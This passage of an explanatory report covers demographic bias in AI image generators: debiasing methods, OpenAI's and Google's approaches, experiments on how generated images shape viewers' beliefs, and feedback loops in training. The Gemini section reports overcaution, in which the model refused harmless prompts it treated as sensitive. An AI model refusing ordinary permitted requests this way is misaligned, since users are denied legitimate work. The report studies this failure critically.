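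To compensate, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. OpenAI automated this with a classifier that estimated the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered rather than the filtered collection. A picture with a probability of 0.8 counted 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times. Afterwards, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original levels.

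Reweighting the training data corrects only the bias that filtering adds. The version of GLIDE trained on unfiltered data was already biased towards showing chief executives as men, and reweighting preserves that bias. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

Developers can also rewrite captions, as Seshadri and colleagues suggested. Captions mention gender mainly in unusual cases. If that changed, the plain word "mechanic" would go with a more representative set of pictures. But removing gender from every caption would leave the model with fewer examples to learn from for prompts that ask for a woman.

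Balanced data may not be enough. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) found a gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion's images of teachers, although the teachers in LAION-5B, the source of its training data, were split almost evenly. Some of that gap may come from the mismatch between training captions and users' prompts. The paper also notes that each idea of fairness would need its own dataset and model.

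### Fine-tuning toward a target mix

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) used it to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate images with a chosen mix of people in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*.

The developer supplies prompts, a target mix and a face classifier. The model draws a batch of people, such as accountants, and the classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's. If eight of ten faces look male and the target is an even split, the method looks for the smallest change that would meet the target, usually altering the three faces that look least clearly male. Training then pushes the model towards drawing women from the starting points that produced those three faces. In practice, the method averages over many random draws from the target and skips pictures where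 the right label is uncertain. Further penalties discourage unrealistic faces and changes to the rest of the picture.

Shen and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 jobs and tested it on 50 others. Their gender score is the gap between men's and women's shares, averaged across jobs. It fell from 0.67, a split of about 84 to 16, to 0.23, or about 62 to 38. With only 60 pictures per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance.

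When the researchers balanced gender and race together, the gender score fell to 0.16 and the race score fell from 0.42 to 0.09, but the share of older people (roughly 40 and over) dropped from 20% to 15%. They then added a target of 25% older people and got 24.8% on average, without losing the other gains. They applied the age target within each gender and racial group, because otherwise the model could have met it by drawing young white women and old Black men.

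The improvement was smaller on prompts that didn't follow the training template. On a more varied set of 40 prompts, including "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

The method also depends on how the classifier defines each group. The researchers merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one category because classifiers struggled to tell some groups apart, so a model could fill that category's quarter of the images with white people alone. Fine-tuning the network that removes noise sometimes degraded skin texture and produced some faces that the classifier labeled as the intended gender but people did not. The researchers recommend adjusting the text encoder instead. Even then, correcting images for jobs, sports and other descriptions all at once seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

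### Steering each picture

Fair Diffusion leaves the trained model alone. A company or user sets up a table of prompts that need correcting, such as "firefighter", with the mix they want. When a prompt matches an entry, the software in effect flips a coin. It then steers the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The noise estimate at each step becomes

ε(no prompt) + w × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)] + γ

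The terms before γ are ordinary guidance, and γ is the extra push chosen by the coin flip. Developers can use a fair coin to aim for an even split, or a weighted one to aim for a split such as 70 to 30.

Friedrich and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations. The median share of women came within four percentage points of 50%, both for occupations previously shown mostly as men and for those previously shown mostly as women. The composition of each picture usually stayed much the same.

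Shen and colleagues object that the method can correct only the jobs someone thought to list in its table. It also had trouble with "dishwasher", for which Stable Diffusion often drew the machine, and gave unreliable results for instructions about non-binary people. The same tool could strengthen a stereotype if someone weighted the coin to favor it. StayFair, the guidance correction, also works at this stage but is mainly meant to keep a model's balance steady across settings.

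Some corrections at this stage make bias worse. One method, debiasVL, removes the biased part of the prompt's embedding. When Shen and colleagues tested it for gender, the bias score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, which means that the images for almost every job showed a single gender.

### Rewriting the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population, and that users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not give the underlying percentages, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It said the technique worked "at the system level" but did not explain what it did. That month, a user on OpenAI's forum complained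 that characters' ethnicity kept changing from one storyboard picture to the next, according to Popular AI's *ChatGPT image bias* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed much more about DALL·E 3. Inside ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 expanded a short request into a detailed one and passed it to the image model. In an early trial, the people in the images mostly looked white, young and female, so OpenAI changed how requests were rewritten to describe more diverse people when the user hadn't specified their appearance.

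Rewriting a prompt can change details the user specified. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Describing one person can also change how another looks. In one example, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When it called the man Asian, the woman tended to look Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect.

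OpenAI knowingly launched a weaker version of the correction to keep the product fast and simple. It had scored several versions on how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only for comparison. Adjusting ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second language model to revise the prompt again raised it to as much as 77.1. The launched version used only the adjusted instructions.

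The system card doesn't give the exact mix OpenAI wanted. Popular AI cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of instructions that Leben obtained from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions required ChatGPT to give each person a gender and an ancestry, and to assign ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later. In January 2024, a developer reported that a request for a girl named Kate making pizza with friends came back with Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern children.

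### What OpenAI disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The system card for GPT-4o's image generator has the fullest figures. In it, OpenAI compared the generator with DALL·E 3 on prompts that didn't specify people's traits.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| Men, prompts for a group | 61% | 56% |
| White people, prompts for one person | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, prompts for one person | 0% | 19% |
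| East Asian people, prompts for one person | 7% | 2% |

GPT-4o's people were more varied overall than DALL·E 3's, though fewer of them looked East Asian. DALL·E 3's figures are surprising because OpenAI had tried to diversify its pictures and found in 2023 that they leaned towards women. That early trial used people's own requests, while the 2025 test used prompts such as "a doctor", and OpenAI may have changed how it rewrote prompts in between. For GPT-4o, the company planned to add more diverse examples during fine-tuning.

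OpenAI has published much less since then. Its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, both from 2026, cover safeguards against harmful content but give no figures for who appears by default and describe no method for diversifying people. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises prompts "for improved performance". Developers can read the revised prompt to check whether it adds a race or gender, but it won't show what the image model fills in afterwards. In the January 2026 audit, about 97% of the people GPT Image 1.5 generated were still white, so any diversifying OpenAI did had little effect on those prompts.

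### Google's pause

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people in early February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users soon shared images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and that many were angry that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google suspended the feature on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

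In that explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, which accounts for the Vikings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan, a senior vice president, denied that Google had wanted Gemini to exclude any group.

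He didn't explain whether the tuning had altered the model, the prompts or both, or how often the faults occurred. The pictures that spread online were the most striking ones, so they can't show how common the problem was. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) concluded that recent attempts to fix stereotypes had failed, either producing no diversity or adding it where it was inappropriate. They left open whether changing prompts would be enough.

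Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back. Google has since restored it. In the January 2026 audit, Google's newer generator drew a visible face every time. About 96% of those people looked white, though the audit included no historical prompts.

OpenAI tests whether its models add demographic variety where it doesn't belong, as in the Viking images. It uses prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expects no variation. The people in the images matched OpenAI's expectations 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. The test leaves out harder cases, such as an ancient port city, where a single ethnicity and a modern mix could both be wrong.

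### Does asking for diversity work?

Users can also ask for diversity themselves. An early suggestion was to add an ethical statement to the prompt, for example that anyone can be a lawyer regardless of gender. When Shen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender bias score fell only from 0.67 to 0.56.

Newer systems respond much more strongly. In the pilot by Raza and colleagues, five models drew people in five jobs, ten times from a plain prompt and ten times from one with explicit instructions to show diversity. The table gives some of the results, and its racial percentages leave out anyone the annotators didn't class as Asian, Black or White.

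| Model and job | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, plain prompt | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, chief executive | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Imagen 4.0, chief executive | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DALL·E 3, chief executive | 70% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 0% | 43% | 70% | 33% |

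FLUX.1-dev's software engineers were close to balanced, with equal shares of the three racial groups. Grok-2's chief executives went from ten men to ten women, a reversal that is very unlikely to be chance. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black.

With the plain prompt, eight of the 25 combinations of model and job produced only men and seven produced only women. With the diversity instructions, none produced only men but 13 produced only women, so about half still didn't show a mixture of men and women. The number of combinations with no white people rose from five to 11.

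One likely reason is that each picture is a separate request, so an instruction to show diversity can lead a model to avoid the usual type every time. Fair Diffusion avoids this by making a new random choice for each picture. A user who wants a mixed set of ten people would probably do better to describe a particular person in each prompt, or to ask for all ten in one picture.

### Who should appear

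The technical papers mostly leave it to others to decide what mix of people the images should show. *FairGen* (2025), for example, describes a way to maintain any chosen mix and treats the question of which mix is fair as out of scope.

Google and OpenAI agree that a model should follow a prompt that specifies who appears. Raghavan wrote that a request for someone walking a dog may call for a range of people, while a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a particular historical setting calls for accuracy. OpenAI wants its model to follow explicit requests even when the result is historically inaccurate, so a user who asks for a Black Viking should get one. The dispute is about prompts where neither the wording nor the context indicates who should appear.

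Developers could make the people in images match the real people of the relevant place. Pictures of nurses would then show viewers roughly who nurses are, and Vikings would need no special rule. Friedrich and colleagues note that their method, which chooses at random who appears, could set the odds using job statistics from the user's country. But many scenes have no statistics, a prompt may not indicate a place, and a company with users everywhere has to choose which place to match. If 90% of the people in a job are men, nine out of ten users who ask for a single picture would still see the familiar image of a man.

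Showing equal shares of women and men in every job would treat both the same and spare developers the search for statistics. Friedrich and colleagues hope such pictures might encourage young people to enter jobs where their gender is rare. They also consider temporarily over-representing a group to draw attention to discrimination.

Equal shares depend on which groups developers choose to count. If the groups are "white" and "not white", half the people should be white, but with the seven racial groups in FairFace, only 14% should be. With the four groups used by Shen and colleagues, white, Middle Eastern and Latino people together get 25%. An equal split also misleads viewers about professions dominated by one group, and it produces Black Vikings unless another part of the system recognises the setting.

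A system could instead vary the mix of people by user or place. OpenAI describes this as its eventual goal and has acknowledged that its defaults may not match any real region. Users in Lagos and Seoul could then each type "a family" and get a plausible local family. But the user may be far from the people in the picture or its viewers, as when a Norwegian charity illustrates a report on Kenya. Location is also a poor guide to which people a user has in mind, and guessing from personal data would be intrusive. Auditors would have to test the system from many places because it would have no single default.

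Asking the user gives the most control to the person who will use the picture and avoids hidden changes. Those changes can make results worse even when they have nothing to do with diversity. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images, and automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. But a picture has hundreds of unspecified details, and few people want to specify the age and skin tone of every person in a picture of a bus stop. When software requests thousands of images automatically, there may be nobody to ask. Users may also choose the stereotype. A less demanding version, proposed by Hutchinson and colleagues, would return pictures of several different people and let the user pick, though that means making more pictures for each request.

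## What repeated exposure to such images does to viewers

The usual hypothesis is that repeatedly seeing one type of person in images changes viewers' beliefs, which could happen in several ways. Viewers may change their estimate of who does a job and come to think, for example, that almost all surgeons are men. They may change their view of who belongs in the job, and so pass over a woman who applies. Or they may change their standard for how real people should look. These beliefs can change separately. Someone can know that most nurses are women, for instance, and still be happy to hire a man.

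Researchers can test whether the content of pictures affects viewers by showing different pictures to different groups and questioning everyone a few minutes later. To test whether repetition also matters, they have to show some people the same type of picture more often than others, and to test whether the change lasts, they have to question people again days or weeks later.

### Experiments with search results

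The earlier evidence comes from image searches rather than generated images. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked American online workers to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, the researchers showed the same people eight pictures presented as search results for a job, with an altered mix of men and women. The participants picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation, then gave their estimate again. The researchers don't report how many people took part.

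The new estimate was, on average, 0.074 + 0.803 × the old estimate + 0.070 × the share of women in the pictures. Someone who had first said 40% would say about 39.5% after seeing eight men and 46.5% after seeing eight women. Kay and colleagues summarise this as an average shift of about 7%, but the estimate moves by seven points only if the pictures change from all men to all women. Raising the share of women in the pictures from 30% to 50% would move it by 1.4 points. The two-week gap came before people saw the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

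The effect of one viewing also doesn't show what many viewings would do. Suppose each viewing moves a person's current estimate of the share of women 7% of the way toward the share in the pictures. Someone who starts at 40% and sees only men would drop to 37% after one viewing, 19% after ten and 1% after fifty. But if each effect wears off before the next viewing, the same person would estimate 37% every time. Both possibilities fit a small shift after one viewing, but they imply very different effects from seeing such pictures for years.

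The most dramatic version is unlikely, because people's starting estimates followed the official figures closely (R² = 0.72) even though these people had presumably seen plenty of stereotyped pictures. The comparison is not strong, however, because search results at the time exaggerated only a little. For a job done equally by men and women, about 45% of the people pictured were women, a much smaller skew than many image generators have.

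Users also help decide which pictures other people see. In another of Kay and colleagues' experiments, participants chose the best of eight pictures to illustrate a job. They tended to pick someone of the gender that holds most of those jobs in reality. A picture of the gender with 90% of the jobs had roughly twice the odds of being chosen as one of the gender with 10%, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or attractive each person looked. If people choose among generated pictures in the same way, the ones they publish will be more stereotyped than the ones the model makes. Later models are also most likely to learn from the published pictures.

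In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) found much larger effects with jobs that few Americans know, such as chandler and peruker (a wigmaker). Participants guessed whether someone in each job was more likely to be a man or a woman, looked at one set of pictures, and guessed again. Some sets were 90% men, like Google's results for "person" in Hungary and Turkey, and others were half men, like the results in Iceland and Finland.

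Judging from the reported test statistics, the 130 participants initially guessed "woman" a little under 40% of the time. After they viewed balanced pictures, the share rose to 58%, reversing the initial male default. After they viewed pictures with 90% men, it was 31%, which was not a statistically significant change.

Participants then chose between a man and a woman who had applied for a job in the profession. Judging from the test statistics, they chose the woman about 64% of the time after seeing balanced pictures and 39% after seeing mostly male ones. This is evidence that the pictures affect beliefs about who belongs in a job as well as who does it. In a follow-up with 137 people, guesses moved about 11 points towards men after pictures with 90% men, and about 32 points towards women after pictures with 70% women. In a third experiment, with 128 people, the pictures again affected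 hiring choices.

The use of unfamiliar jobs probably explains much of the difference from Kay and colleagues' result. People who have met many nurses have good reason to ignore eight pictures of nurses, but they may know nothing about perukers except what the pictures show. The form of the question also matters, because a person whose estimate rises from 45% to 55% women has moved only ten points but will switch from "man" to "woman" if those are the only two answers.

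### Pictures compared with text

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested whether pictures influence people more than text does, since a picture of a person can seldom leave out gender. They recruited 423 people to match the American population and split them into three groups. In two groups, each person searched Google for descriptions of 22 jobs, either in images or in news text. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated a job from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

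People who searched for images of jobs gave more strongly gendered ratings than people who read text or people who searched for apples and guitars, by 0.06 on average. If the ends of the scale mean "all women" and "all men", that is like raising an estimate of one gender's share of a job from 60% to 63%. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which participants rated at −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after searching for images. Reading text had no detectable effect compared with searching for apples and guitars.

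Guilbeault and colleagues also argue that a gendered picture influences people more than an equally gendered text. The average strength of ratings was 0.41 among people who uploaded a gendered picture and 0.35 among those who uploaded a gendered text. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose what to upload. Someone who already thinks of models as women may be more likely to pick a picture of a woman.

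The researchers also gave participants an Implicit Association Test, which measured how readily they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group, but the difference between the image and text groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Three days later, the image group was still the only one that differed significantly from the control group. This lasting effect concerns only a general association between gender and academic subjects, because participants rated individual jobs only during the original session, which took about 35 minutes.

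The experiment replicated the main result of an earlier, nearly identical one by the same team. The implicit scores were less consistent between the two experiments, and Guilbeault and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

### Three hundred glimpses of financial managers

Search results and generated images may affect people in similar ways, but only experiments with generated images can confirm this. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used 100 pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1. White men made up 85% of them and white women 11%.

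The 100 participants first completed 100 rounds in which they saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then watched 100 displays of three AI-generated financial managers, each lasting 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at an image on a phone. The other half saw abstract patterns called fractals. Everyone then repeated the first task.

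| Person chosen | Before generated managers | After generated managers | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

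Choices of white men rose by 5.8 points in the group that saw the generated managers and fell by 1.1 points in the other group, a difference of about seven points (95% interval 1 to 13). About half of the gain came from fewer choices of Asian women. Choices of white women and Asian men, who each share one trait with the typical generated manager, barely changed.

Only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men, so the pictures moved people's choices further from the actual makeup of that workforce. Glickman and Sharot replicated the result in a second experiment with a slightly different task. The effect is still modest for 300 glimpses, and it concerns only one job.

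### Six chefs and six beards

Some stereotypes concern how alike the members of a group look. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, measured this in SDXL, then tested whether it affects viewers. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups and calculated how closely each face resembled the others in its group. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least. In a sample of pictures, every Middle Eastern man had brown skin and a beard.

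The software may account for some of the difference, as in the study of surnames, places and jobs. After the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on varied photographs from Flickr, average similarity among Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, where 1 means identical.

The participants in the experiments were Americans recruited online, and each saw six generated pictures. The "non-inclusive" sets came from SDXL, and the "inclusive" sets from versions that the researchers had altered to produce more variety.

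| Subject | Non-inclusive set | Inclusive set | Question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | All white | Six racial groups | What percentage are white? |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | All men | Half men | What percentage are men? |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Varied facial hair | What percentage have beards? |
| Middle Eastern women | All with covered heads | Half with covered heads | What percentage cover their heads? |

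For each question, 135 other people answered without seeing any pictures. Compared with them, people who saw the inclusive sets gave lower percentages on all four questions, and people who saw the non-inclusive sets gave higher percentages on three. The exception was the question about race in the three jobs, where seeing six white faces had no significant effect. Perhaps participants already thought of these jobs as mostly white, much as Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants already thought of unfamiliar professions as male.

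The procedure may have encouraged people to answer in line with the pictures. Participants described the facial hair of the man in each of six pictures, then estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Many could have guessed what the researchers were interested in, or used the pictures as a hint because they had little else to go on. Their estimates may not reflect lasting beliefs.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but that is right only if people's original estimates were too high. For a job that is 80% men, seeing a set of images in which half the people are men could make estimates less accurate.

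### Attractive faces in a pile of applications

The audit by Alvero and colleagues found that generated faces also tend to be better-looking than those in photographs of real people. In a separate experiment, the team tested whether such faces put real people at a disadvantage. They asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer-facing job, using a written profile and a picture.

All participants first rated the same four candidates. They then saw twelve test candidates, who were the same for everyone, mixed with eight profiles whose pictures varied by group. One group saw ordinary photographs in these eight profiles, another saw retouched versions of those photographs, and the third saw generated faces. Each profile's written qualifications were the same for every group. The table shows how participants judged the test candidates, all of whom had photographs of real people.

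| Pictures on the other eight profiles | Test candidates advanced to interview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% |
| Generated faces | 72.5% |

Seeing the generated faces led viewers to offer real candidates about one fewer interview for every twenty applications. Viewers also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower for how hireable they seemed and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

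The evidence for the fall in interviews is fairly weak. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effects, so they used one-sided tests, and all three results were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With two-sided tests and the same correction, only the result for trustworthiness would be significant (p = 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the other two).

The retouched photographs were also a poor match for the generated faces. Retouching smoothed and brightened the skin, which raised an automated attractiveness score by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Human raters had given the generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 and the ordinary photographs 2.99. Photographs of real people as attractive as the generated faces might have had the same effect. Alvero and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s in which seeing very attractive people made others look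 less attractive. The generated faces also differed from the photographs in polish and in the mix of people shown.

Participants rated the profiles with generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than those with ordinary photographs, so a general suspicion of applicants, caused by obviously artificial pictures, doesn't explain the result well.

The team chose very attractive faces. Human raters gave even GPT Image 1.5, whose faces scored highest in the audit, an average of about 5.2, so ordinary output would probably have a weaker effect. The consequences for real applicants also depend on how an employer selects people. If the employer interviews the best five and every candidate's rating falls equally, the same five get interviews. The harm is clearer when candidates must meet a fixed standard, or when only some of them use generated portraits.

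### Whether a label helps

Labelling pictures as AI-generated might weaken their influence if viewers stop treating them as evidence about the world. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly for either the inclusive or the non-inclusive sets.

Labels could still be useful despite this result. The researchers chose sample sizes to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. More importantly, neither label presented the pictures as photographs. Viewers know that an artist can draw anyone, and may discount an artist's picture as much as one made by AI. On a news site or in a company brochure, the relevant comparison is between a labelled picture and one that readers take for a photograph.

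Glickman and Sharot told everyone in the generated-image group that the pictures of managers came from Stable Diffusion, and the pictures still affected their choices. The label therefore didn't remove the effect. It may have reduced it, but no group saw the same pictures without the label, so there is no way to tell.

In a different task, judgements influenced participants more when they were labelled as coming from AI. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and after each answer they saw a judgement that leaned towards "sad". When the researchers truthfully said that this judgement came from AI, participants' own "sad" answers rose to 61% by the end. When the researchers attributed the same judgements to another person, the figure was 55%. The correct figure was 50%. This may be because people trust AI more than a stranger to judge facial expressions,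 though they have less reason to trust it about who works in finance.

### One sitting or many

The experiments on pictures of people compared different types of picture but did not vary how often participants saw the same type. They therefore show the effect of a particular set of pictures in one sitting, but not how much each additional picture adds to that effect.

| Experiment | What each person saw | When the researchers measured the effect |
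|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Eight pictures per job | Immediately |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | One set of pictures per job | Same session |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Search results for 22 jobs | Same session, with the implicit test repeated after three days |
| Glickman and Sharot | 300 glimpses of financial managers | Same session |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Six pictures | Immediately |
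| Alvero and colleagues | Eight generated faces | Same session |

Glickman and Sharot found a shift of about seven points after 300 glimpses, and Kay and colleagues found a similar shift after eight pictures. Comparing these results can't show how the effect changes with more exposure, because the two experiments used different jobs, questions and pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that everyday exposure may have a cumulative effect, but they did not test this. Kay and colleagues rely on cultivation theory, which holds that what people see on television gradually shapes their beliefs about the world.

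The best evidence of a cumulative effect comes from the task with happy and sad faces. Participants answered "sad" 51% of the time in the first of six blocks of trials with the AI and 61% in the last. In a separate task, participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right and saw an algorithm's estimate, which was always either correct or too high. Their own overestimates grew by about one percentage point with each block.

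Those participants repeatedly tried to answer a question and then learned from an answer to it. Someone scrolling past pictures of managers isn't estimating anything and gets no answers. Participants also had no real-life experience between sessions to counteract what they learned from the tasks, whereas a person who sees a hundred pictures of male doctors may also have a female doctor.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment on financial managers could test repetition with few changes. The researchers could show different groups 3, 30 or 300 pictures of the same type, then ask participants to choose again a week later. A shift that grew with the number of pictures and lasted the week would support the hypothesis that repeated exposure has a cumulative, lasting effect. If three pictures had as much effect as 300, or the shift was gone by the next day, the pictures people had seen most recently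 would better explain the results so far.

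## What happens when generated images are used to train new models

Generated images can affect later models even if hardly anyone looks at them. Suppose someone posts a generated picture of an engineer online, a web scraper collects it with its caption, and a developer trains a new model on it. If the first model drew too many men, the new model's training data will contain more men, and the new model may add a skew of its own.

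### Two points per round

Suppose 60% of the people in web photographs of some job are men, and the share of men in every model's pictures is two percentage points higher than in its training data. The first model learns only from photographs and draws 62% men. If each later model learns only from the pictures of the one before, the second draws 64% and the tenth 80%.

The skew barely grows if only a tenth of each new collection is generated and the rest is photographs. The second model's data then contain 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 62 = 60.2% men, so it draws 62.2%, and later models draw only slightly more. If developers filter out every generated picture, all the models draw 62%. In general, when a share *a* of the data is generated, the skew levels off at 2 / (1 − *a*) points.

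| Generated share of new data | Men, second model | Men, tenth model | Men, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 10% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 50% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 63.8% | 73% | 80% |
| 100% | 64% | 80% | 100% |

Filtering out generated images helps even if the filter misses some. If half of a collection is generated and a filter removes four in five of the generated images, their share falls to 17% and the eventual figure falls from 64% to 62.4%.

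The example holds only if every model errs in the same direction. The single round of training that Zhang and colleagues measured can't confirm this, because they counted shifts in both directions. If the direction were random each time, ten shifts of two points would typically leave a model about six points from where it started, not twenty. But Kay and colleagues' experiment with search results suggests that people may prefer to post the more stereotyped pictures, which would add to the skew.

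### Replacing photographs with generated pictures

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested a single round of training on generated images. They used the captions of about 2.8 million images from CC3M, a web collection, as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the original images with generated ones and trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on each resulting dataset.

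The results were mixed. One test measured how often OpenCLIP found the right picture for a caption. As the share of generated images in the training data rose, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Around half of the study's twelve comparisons showed no clear trend.

The researchers also trained two captioning models, ClipCap and one they call Transformer, on another collection, COCO, with the same replacements. They removed words that reveal a person's gender or skin tone from the captions, then had a classifier guess the missing trait. The scores below show how much more the models' captions revealed about the trait than human captions did, so a score above zero means a model amplified the bias in its data.

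| Generated share | ClipCap, gender | ClipCap, skin tone | Transformer, gender | Transformer, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

ClipCap and Transformer both amplified bias even when trained only on the original images. Adding generated images clearly worsened this only for skin tone in ClipCap. Transformer's gender bias score doubled when 20% of the training images were generated, but fell below its starting value at the highest share. A study that tested only one mixture could therefore have found either a large increase in bias or a reduction.

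Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias didn't rise consistently. First, the original images were already skewed. In COCO's validation set, 69% of the pictures labelled by gender showed men and 90% of those labelled by skin tone showed lighter-skinned people, so adding generated pictures with a similar skew would change little. Second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurred faces in groups, which may have kept the new models from learning to associate anything with gender or age. Better generators wouldn't have this effect.

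The prompts may be another reason. Seshadri and colleagues found much less exaggeration when they used training captions as prompts than when they used short prompts. Chen and colleagues used full captions, so their generated pictures may have been less skewed than the ones people make and post.

None of the models trained in the study generates images, so the study can't show whether a later image generator would draw more men. The results are indirectly relevant to generators because many of them use a CLIP-type encoder to process prompts. The training set was also less than 1% the size of the original CLIP's.

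### Chains of generators

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a small image generator on real pictures, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued this way for many rounds. The generators were variational autoencoders, an older kind that learns to compress pictures into short lists of numbers and rebuild the pictures from those numbers.

One chain began with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 42% of the people are men. Within ten generations, the share of men in the generated pictures fell to zero. Another chain began with FairFace, where gender and race are close to balanced. Its pictures deteriorated badly, but the researchers report that this balance remained.

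The disappearance of men is consistent with the majority taking over, but the same chain also moved towards faces labelled "unattractive", even though slightly more than half of the original photographs were labelled "attractive". Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which type will dominate. Classifiers trained on the original photographs assigned the labels, and by the fifth generation at the latest the pictures were too degraded to be useful for training other models. The figure of zero for men may therefore partly reflect how a classifier labels a badly smeared face.

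In tests with coloured handwritten digits, training each generator on half real and half generated pictures greatly slowed the decline. Choosing training pictures so that each group appeared about equally often preserved more of the balance in the celebrity chain, but couldn't keep the groups even.

They also found that the drift is easy to miss. When they checked each classifier in a chain against labels from the previous one, it seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair, because the two had drifted together. Developers need to keep some of the original data to compare new models with.

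The two studies' results differ mainly because they tested different parts of the loop. Chen and colleagues tested one round, with a capable generator and models that label or describe pictures. Wyllie and colleagues tested many rounds, with weak generators and, in the celebrity chain, no new photographs. They call this a worst case, and it matches the bottom row of the first table. Neither study tested the most realistic case, in which developers train several generations of large image generators on mostly real photographs.

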